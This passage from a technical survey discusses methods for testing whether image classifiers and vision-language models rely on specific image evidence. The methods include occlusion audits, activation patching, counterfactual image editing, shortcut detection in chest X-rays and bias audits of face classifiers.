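*Evidence-RL* uses the margin as a reward in training, so of two correct answers, the one that depends more on the evidence region gets a higher reward. In one example, two answers both gave the number of wheels on a car as four. One was based on the assumption that the car had the usual two at the front and two at the back. The other was based on a count of one at the front, two at the back and a spare, and received about seven times the reward. This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. On FREAK, its accuracy rose from 12.2% to 26.4%.

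*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit in which a black rectangle covers the area a radiologist has marked for a finding. As a control, a rectangle of the same size covers another area, normally the mirror image on the other side of the chest. A vision-language model (VLM) counts as using the image only if covering the marked area changes more answers than covering the control area, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is above zero. The mirrored area is a good control because it usually shows similar anatomy, whereas a corner of the X-ray may show almost none. It works less well for a disease that affects both lungs, because both rectangles then hide evidence.

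### Checking medical reports phrase by phrase

Some statements in a medical report may depend on the image while others don't. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore test each phrase separately in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They look for phrases that the image doesn't support, such as "the heart is normal in size" for an X-ray that shows an enlarged heart. Their method is also called CLEAR, but it is unrelated to the image-editing method of that name.

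The method splits a VLM's report into short phrases and uses another model, MAIRA-2, to find the image region each phrase refers to. It blurs that region, has the VLM write a new report, and looks for the phrase most similar to the original. A medical CLIP-type model also measures how much the blur reduces the match between the image and the phrase. A small trained model combines these results with other features into a risk score.

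Many phrases that a VLM still writes after a region is blurred are true, so it would be wrong to count them all as unsupported. "No fracture" describes an absence, and blurring one region may give the VLM no reason to drop the phrase. Other findings are spread over the whole image, so the unblurred parts still support them. Some phrases are standard wording in most reports. A VLM may write "the ribs appear intact" because the wording is common, and the phrase can be true even though the VLM didn't rely on the image to produce it.

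The wording alone can't show whether a statement is true either. One report correctly stated that there was no pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) or pneumothorax (air around the lungs), and the phrase received a risk of 0.25. Another report made nearly the same statement about a patient who had a small effusion, and the phrase received a risk of 0.76.

Zou and colleagues measure performance by how often a randomly chosen unsupported phrase gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would give 50%. Their method scored 79.8% on reports that MedGemma, a medical VLM, wrote about X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, while the best earlier method scored 76.6%. Two language models labeled the phrases for this test by comparing each report with a reference report, and Zou and colleagues kept only the labels on which both models agreed.

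They also built a cleaner test from 100 true phrases and 100 false ones. Each false phrase differs from a true one in a single detail, such as left instead of right, and two clinicians reviewed all the labels. The method scored 80.1% on phrases for reports and 82.1% on phrases for questions.

Most of the remaining errors involve phrases that deny a finding or call something normal. Such phrases make up 79.6% of the supported phrases the method wrongly flagged and 87.4% of the unsupported phrases it missed.

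The results hardly depend on how the method alters the region. For MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR, the score was between 79.6% and 79.8% with blur, a mask, the average value or noise, and a blur radius of 5 worked as well as one of 20. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the type of edit would also make little difference if the trained model relied mostly on its other features. Some of these don't require an edited image, such as how well the phrase matched the original image and whether the phrase asserts a finding. Running the method without the blurred image would show how much the intervention contributes, and blurring another region of the same size would show whether the location matters.

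### Copying visual tokens from one image to another

Testers can also intervene inside a VLM to find out at what stage a region affects the answer. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, use pairs of images that differ in one marked region, with the same question for both. In one example, the traffic light differs and the question is "Can I cross the light now?" The VLM judges whether the combination of image and question is safe and answers only "Yes" or "No", so testers don't have to score sentences. P is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers.

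They run the VLM on both images and store the vector for every token at each layer of its language model. Then they run the unsafe image again, but at one layer they replace the vectors of the visual tokens in the marked region with those from the safe image. The remaining layers run as usual. This technique is called activation patching. They measure its effect by

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe)/(P_safe − P_unsafe).

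If P is 0.9 for the safe image and 0.1 for the unsafe one, and patching raises P for the unsafe image to 0.7, the recovery is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A recovery of 1 means that the copied vectors shift the answer all the way to the safe image's answer. In separate runs, they patch only the last token of the input, whose vector the VLM uses to predict its answer.

Copying the region's visual tokens has a substantial effect in the early layers. This effect shrinks in later layers and is close to zero before copying the last token's vector starts to have a strong effect. The table gives the first layer, counting from 0, at which copying the last token's vector produces an average recovery above 0.5.

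| Model | Number of layers | First layer above 0.5 | Recovery one layer earlier | Recovery at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The last token seems to have received the necessary image information, directly or through other tokens, by about this depth, so changing the visual tokens afterwards has little effect. The same pattern appeared when one word of the question changed instead of the image, for example from "behind the railing" to "beyond the railing".

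A tester who intervenes only in late layers could wrongly conclude that a traffic light in the image is irrelevant to the answer. *Evidence-RL* avoids this by replacing visual tokens before they enter the language model.

By this depth, the last token's vector also predicts the VLM's answer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues scored each vector by how far it lay along the average difference between safe and unsafe examples. At the layers in the table, a randomly chosen input that the VLM called safe scored higher than one it called unsafe at least 94% of the time. When the inputs were grouped by their correct labels instead, the figure levelled off at 75–82%, because the VLMs were often wrong.

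These results come from few examples, because patching requires pairs on which the VLM answers correctly for both images. Only 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 pairs met this condition for the three models, in the order of the table. The image editor also made changes outside the marked region in all but 14 of the 60 pairs. Copying the region's tokens never fully reproduced the other answer on average, even in early layers, which may be due to these extra changes or to the image encoder spreading information about the region to the tokens around it. Repeating the analysis on the 14 pairs without extra changes would rule out the first explanation, though a given model may answer correctly for both images in only a few of them.

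## Whether an edit changes only what it was meant to change

The difference f(x) − f(x′) between a model's outputs for the original and edited images is exact, at least if the model has no random steps. Attributing this difference to one factor, such as the snow or a person's age, assumes that the two images differ in nothing else that affects the model's output. That assumption is often wrong. In the activation-patching experiment, for instance, the image editor had altered something outside the marked region in most of the pairs.

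Let x* be an ideal edit, in which only the intended factor is different. The measured difference then has two parts:

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x*)] + [f(x*) − f(x′)].

The first bracket is the effect of the intended factor, and the second is the effect of everything else the edit changed. Suppose an X-ray classifier gives "enlarged heart" a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 after an edit that shrinks the heart but also erases a pacemaker. If shrinking the heart alone would have given 0.7, the smaller heart accounts for 0.2 of the drop and the missing pacemaker for 0.4, but the tester sees only the total of 0.6. Control edits, such as redrawing a photograph from its own caption, help estimate the second bracket, but they miss side effects that occur only with the main edit.

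### Why data can't settle what the edited image should look like

Nobody has x*, and for some edits it isn't clear what x* should look like. If a young man in a photograph had been old, he might or might not have had grey hair. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) examined whether a generator could learn the answer from data in *Counterfactual Image Editing*. In their model, labelled factors such as age, gender and hair colour, which may affect one another, combine with unlabelled influences to produce the photograph. They prove that photographs and their labels almost never determine the counterfactual image uniquely. Adding a causal diagram, which shows how the factors influence one another, doesn't solve the problem.

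For example, let X and U be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. We can see X and a third quantity, Y, but not U. Y might equal U, or it might equal X xor U, which is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are the same.

| | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each combination of X and Y | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 50% | 50% |
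| A case with X = 0 and Y = 0: what Y would have been had X been 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, U must be 0 under either rule. Changing X to 1 then leaves Y at 0 if Y = U, but changes it to 1 if Y = X xor U. More data wouldn't help, because nobody can observe the same toss of U with both values of X.

Pan and Bareinboim give an example of the same form, where X is age and Y is smiling. One generator preserves whether a person is smiling when it changes their age, and another always reverses it. Both produce the same distribution of faces and labels, so a perfect fit to the training photographs doesn't show which generator a tester has.

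They also work through the grey hair example, in an invented population where 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. In one model, chance decides separately at each age, so a young man without grey hair would have had it with probability 0.4 had he been old. In another, anyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old. Then 20% of people would be grey only when old, and 80% aren't grey when young, so the probability is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At the other extreme, nobody would be grey at both ages, and the probability would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. All three models fit the data and the same causal diagram, so the data and diagram only narrow the answer to between 0.25 and 0.5.

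Pan and Bareinboim aim for a weaker goal. The user lists the features that matter, and the generator has to keep their probabilities within the range that the data and the diagram allow. Ageing doesn't change gender, for example, so the range for gender is a single value and a man has to remain a man. Features not on the list may change freely. This is reasonable for someone who wants a convincing older portrait, but the model under test may rely on a feature that nobody thought to list.

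### Which tests need the missing answer

Most tests of reliance don't need the edited image to match how the scene would really have looked. If a tester replaces the snow behind a dog with grass, the classifier's output on the edited image, f(x′), shows how it responds to that dog on that grass. The tester can compare the original and edited images, see what differs, and report the effect of exactly that difference.

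To audit how a model treats a particular person, an auditor has to know which other features would have changed along with the edited one. For example, an auditor might ask whether a classifier that rates job applicants from photographs would have rated a woman differently had she been older. If the classifier responds to grey hair but not to wrinkles, the answer depends on whether her hair would have turned grey.

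The same applies to some scores that summarise many individual cases. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define the necessity of an attribute A as

NEC = P(ŷ_{A←â} | a, y).

Among images where the attribute is a and the classifier gave the positive answer y, the necessity score is the probability that it would have given the negative answer ŷ had the attribute been â. The sufficiency score covers the reverse case, in which adding the attribute turns a negative answer into a positive one.

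The coins show how far such a score can be off. If a classifier correctly reports whether a face is smiling, ageing would never change its answer for young people who aren't smiling under the rule Y = U, and would always change it under Y = X xor U. Yet the share of "smiling" answers after ageing is 50% under both rules. The population average can therefore be known without knowing which individual answers would change.

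Alipour and colleagues generate the edited faces with a network that has learned how to shift a generator's internal vector for each attribute. Editing one attribute also changes others, which they see as a sign that the network produces realistic faces and accounts for links between attributes. But the network learned those links from which attributes occur together, and co-occurrence isn't enough to determine the scores.

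### Makeup, hair and skin in edited faces

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, audited a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA's celebrity portraits. On real photographs, it wrongly reported a smile for 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. The two groups contain different people, so makeup may not be the reason. To change the makeup on the same face, Denton and colleagues used a GAN, a type of generator that turns a vector z into an image G(z):

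1. They trained an encoder to estimate the vector z behind an image.
2. They encoded 800 portraits with heavy makeup and 800 without, with equal shares of smiling faces in both groups.
3. They fitted a linear classifier that separates the two groups of vectors, and took the direction d at right angles to its boundary.
4. They generated pairs of faces, G(z) and G(z + d), and averaged the change in the smile score, f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)).

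Moving along the makeup direction sometimes also changed the hair or added or removed a beard, because these features are correlated with makeup in CelebA. Denton and colleagues point out that when the score changes a lot, the classifier may therefore be responding to makeup or to something else that changed with it. When they looked at the images, the mouths seemed nearly identical even where the classifier's answer had flipped. This suggests that the classifier relies on something other than the smile, but doesn't establish that it is makeup. They proposed asking people which attributes they see changing in each pair of images, but had not yet done this on a large scale.

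Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, give the generator a causal diagram of the attributes. When the tester changes an attribute, their method also updates every attribute that depends on it in the diagram, then generates the face. They acknowledge that the diagram alone isn't enough, and assume that the equations behind it are simple enough to estimate from data.

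Their generator doesn't reproduce photographs perfectly, so they compare each edited face with the generator's unedited copy of the original. Flaws that both versions share then can't explain a change in the classifier's output. They test a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label, using 10,000 test images. They measure bias as the share of labels that change to "attractive" minus the share that change away from it.

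| Change to the image | Labels that change | Of these, towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

Even mirroring the image changes 7.3% of the labels, so most of the 10.3% for black hair may come from faces near the classifier's threshold. The result for pale skin is much clearer. Adding it to an edit that already changes the hair raises the bias by 0.12 to 0.14, so the hair can't explain the increase. Brightness alone can't explain it either, since brightening the whole image changes about as many labels, but equally in both directions. The edit might still have added something else associated with pale skin in CelebA,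 such as makeup. Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier to give each face and its edited version similar scores. This reduced the bias for black hair and pale skin to 0.032 and lowered accuracy only from 82.6% to 82.3%.

### Medical devices in edited X-rays

Editing a chest X-ray may unintentionally remove a medical device. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 170,000 X-rays with short captions and edited images by changing the caption, as LANCE does (*Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*). Changing the caption to "no cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) also removed the pacemaker, but left other devices in place. The captions mentioned only "support devices" in general, never pacemakers, so the generator must have learned the link between pacemakers and enlarged hearts from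 the images.

The link has medical reasons, since people with heart disease receive pacemakers and a pacemaker can itself contribute to an enlarged heart. But a patient with a normal-sized heart could still need a pacemaker. Kumar and colleagues show the effect in example images and don't report how often it occurs.

Their usual quality measures would barely have revealed the problem. Their disease edits stayed closer to the original image than those of an older method based on a causal diagram (a perceptual distance of 0.12 versus 0.17) and changed a disease classifier's output more (by 0.89 versus 0.81). A pacemaker covers few pixels, so erasing it barely affects the distance. If the disease classifier relies on pacemakers, erasing one also makes the edit look more successful.

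A device can also disappear because the classifier under test relies on it, in which case the change is a finding about the classifier. In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set up such a case by drawing a black dot on most X-rays that showed fluid around the lungs and on few healthy ones, in a ratio of 90 to 10. The classifier trained on these images relied almost entirely on the dot. It recognised 97% of patients with fluid when the dot was there but only 2.2% when it wasn't.

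They then used a diffusion model, guided by this classifier, to search for edits that flip its answer. The dot survived in only 26% of the edited images. In the rest, the search had mostly added or removed a dot, which correctly shows what the classifier relies on. DeCoDEx prevents this by adding a detector for the dot to the search, which minimises

λ_c L_class + λ_d L_det + λ_p L_perc.

L_class and L_perc have the same roles as in DiME. The new term, L_det, penalises edits that change whether the detector finds a dot. Fathi and colleagues ran the same comparison with real support devices, such as tubes.

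| | Artefact preserved | Classifier's answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| Dot, without detector | 25.8% | 89.8% |
| Dot, with detector | 97.8% | 100% |
| Support devices, without detector | 76.3% | 97.0% |
| Support devices, with detector | 99.0% | 89.0% |

Fathi and colleagues describe the edits made with the detector as more accurate explanations. These edits may show the disease more accurately, but they are misleading about the classifier. They change the lower corners of the lungs, so someone who saw only these edits might conclude that the classifier relies on signs of fluid there.

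The edits show that something other than the dot can flip the answer. To test whether the disease was responsible, Fathi and colleagues added 200 of these images to the training data. Accuracy on healthy patients with a dot rose from 8% to 53.1%, compared with 16.6% when they added images made without the detector. For patients with fluid but no dot, it rose only from 2.2% to 12.1%. The edited images therefore seem to contain some real signs of disease. But Fathi and colleagues acknowledge that the method also makes small changes all over the image. These may contribute to the flips.

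A detector helps preserve only the artefact it was trained to find, so the tester has to suspect that artefact beforehand. The support-device detector was wrong on 8% to 21% of images, depending on the group. If the same detector was used both to guide the edits and to count the preserved devices, the 99.0% preservation rate is probably too high.

### Confining the edit with a mask

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) edit the suspected shortcut itself, in this case a pacemaker. Their method, FastDiME, uses a separate pacemaker classifier to guide the removal and then runs the diagnostic classifier on the edited image, so the edit doesn't depend on the model under test. They trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it couldn't use signs of the disease to predict whether a patient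 had a pacemaker.

FastDiME also limits where the image can change. From halfway through the process, it compares its current estimate of the finished image with the original at every step, keeps changes only where the two differ most, and restores the rest. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, the average difference from the original was 0.090, compared with 0.111 for DiME. When the target was a smile, an average of 3.12 facial attributes changed, compared with 3.72 for DiME. However, the mask that selects these regions is based on the edit itself, so if the generator strongly alters the heart as well as the pacemaker, the mask allows both changes. The mask check in EDCT-Bench has a similar limitation.

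Weng and colleagues checked the whole procedure on classifiers that should rely on a shortcut to different degrees. They trained each classifier on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the label. They then removed the shortcut from test images that had it and added it to those that didn't. The table gives the average size of the change in the classifier's score.

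| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The scores change more when the shortcut was more useful in training, as they should. But they also change for the 50% classifiers, even though the shortcut was not useful in training them. A change of 0.12 after a pacemaker edit is therefore weak evidence by itself that a classifier relies on the pacemaker.

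The direction of the change is more informative. Removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.40 on average for the 100% classifier and by 0.14 for the 75% one, but raised it by 0.01 for the 50% one. The 50% classifier's individual changes nearly cancel out, which suggests that they come from small disturbances in the image rather than the pacemaker. For the 50% age classifier, removing a smile lowered the score by 0.09, and adding one also lowered it, by 0.04. If the smile were responsible, opposite edits should move the score in opposite directions, so both edits probably change something else about the face.

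### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

When there is no true counterfactual image to compare with, researchers can check whether an editing method behaves consistently. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives three such checks from properties that hold in every causal model. Let F(x, a, a′) be the edited version of image x when its attributes change from a to a′, and let d be the distance between two images. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the average difference between pixels for d. The checks are:

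- **Composition:** an edit that changes nothing should return the original. The error is d(x, F(x, a, a)).
- **Reversibility:** an edit followed by its opposite should also return the original. The error is d(x, F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a)).
- **Effectiveness:** the edited image should have the requested attributes. The error is the difference between a′ and the attributes that a separate predictor finds in the edited image.

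According to *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), these properties are both necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in a causal model. A method that passes perfectly is therefore consistent with some causal model, but it may be the wrong one. For example, both coin rules pass. Under Y = X xor U, changing X from 0 to 1 turns the pair (0, 0) into (1, 1), and changing it back restores (0, 0). A generator that reverses the smile whenever it changes the age can also get a perfect score on all three checks if the predictor measures only age. Adding a smile predictor would reveal the error, so it helps to also check the attributes that should stay the same.

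The checks also can't rank methods by themselves. As *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, a method that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility, although it is useless. Only effectiveness reveals the failure, and it depends on the predictor used to measure it. If a predictor of enlarged hearts relies on pacemakers, an edit that removes only the pacemaker will count as a success.

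Some simple images avoid this dependence. Dash and colleagues used handwritten digits, whose stroke thickness and brightness can be measured with a formula. They requested thicknesses such as 1, 3 and 5, and brightness values such as 68, 120 and 224. Their method had a median error of 0.41 for thickness and 10.7 for brightness, compared with 0.25 and 12.5 for DeepSCM, an earlier method. No such formula exists for attributes like an enlarged heart or attractiveness.

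Later work has made the checks stricter or adapted them to new generators. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* already applies the same edit repeatedly, so that small flaws build up until they are visible. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests testing whether the order of edits affects the result, for instance by comparing changes made one at a time with the same changes made together. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition, which it considers ill-defined for diffusion models with this type of guidance. Such guidance exaggerates the requested attributes, so the image may change even when it already matches the request. Results for such a generator therefore don't show how much of an edit's effect comes from the redrawing alone.

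### Cues that aren't regions

These remedies all work best when the cue is confined to specific parts of the image. Colour cast, surface texture, sharpness and scanner type affect every region at once, so removing a segment can't isolate them.

Suppose a classifier's score is the average blueness of the visible pixels, and a photograph has an even blue cast of 0.6. If we delete one or more segments and average only the remaining pixels, the score is still 0.6. A deletion test would therefore show no reliance on anything, although the cast determines the score. Removing the cast from the whole image would lower the score to zero.

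The tester can often edit such cues without a generator. Rescaling the three colour channels removes a cast, and multiplying all pixel values changes the brightness, so the tester knows exactly what happened to each pixel. Dash and colleagues' brightness edit, which is of this type, changed 19.2% of the "attractive" labels. The classifier therefore relies on brightness as defined here, even though the labels changed about equally in both directions.

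To test reliance on sharpness and fine detail, the tester can use the Fourier transform to weaken only the fine patterns in an image. Li and colleagues use a related edit in ImageNet-E, making only the background busy or smooth. But weakening fine patterns can also remove content. In an X-ray, it may hide a hairline fracture, so a lower score could mean that the classifier relies on sharpness or that the fracture is no longer visible.

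Texture is harder to change while keeping everything else fixed. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues redrew photographs with the texture of another object, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and recorded which of the two classes a network predicted. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly predicted the class that matched the texture. Because each image contains evidence for two classes, the test shows whether shape or texture has more influence when they conflict. A network that predicts "elephant" may still rely on shape when the two agree.

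Scanner type and other recording conditions are the hardest cues to edit without changing anything else. Sivanesan, in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Medical Imaging with Contextual Integration of DICOM Metadata*, notes that X-rays carry information about how they were taken, including the direction of the beam. When the beam passes through the chest from front to back, the heart is further from the detector and looks larger than when it passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed front to back, so the direction also predicts disease. An edit that changed the apparent direction would have to change the size of the heart, which a classifier for enlarged hearts should rely on. Two real X-rays of the same patient, taken in both directions on the same day, would be better evidence for this cue than any edit.
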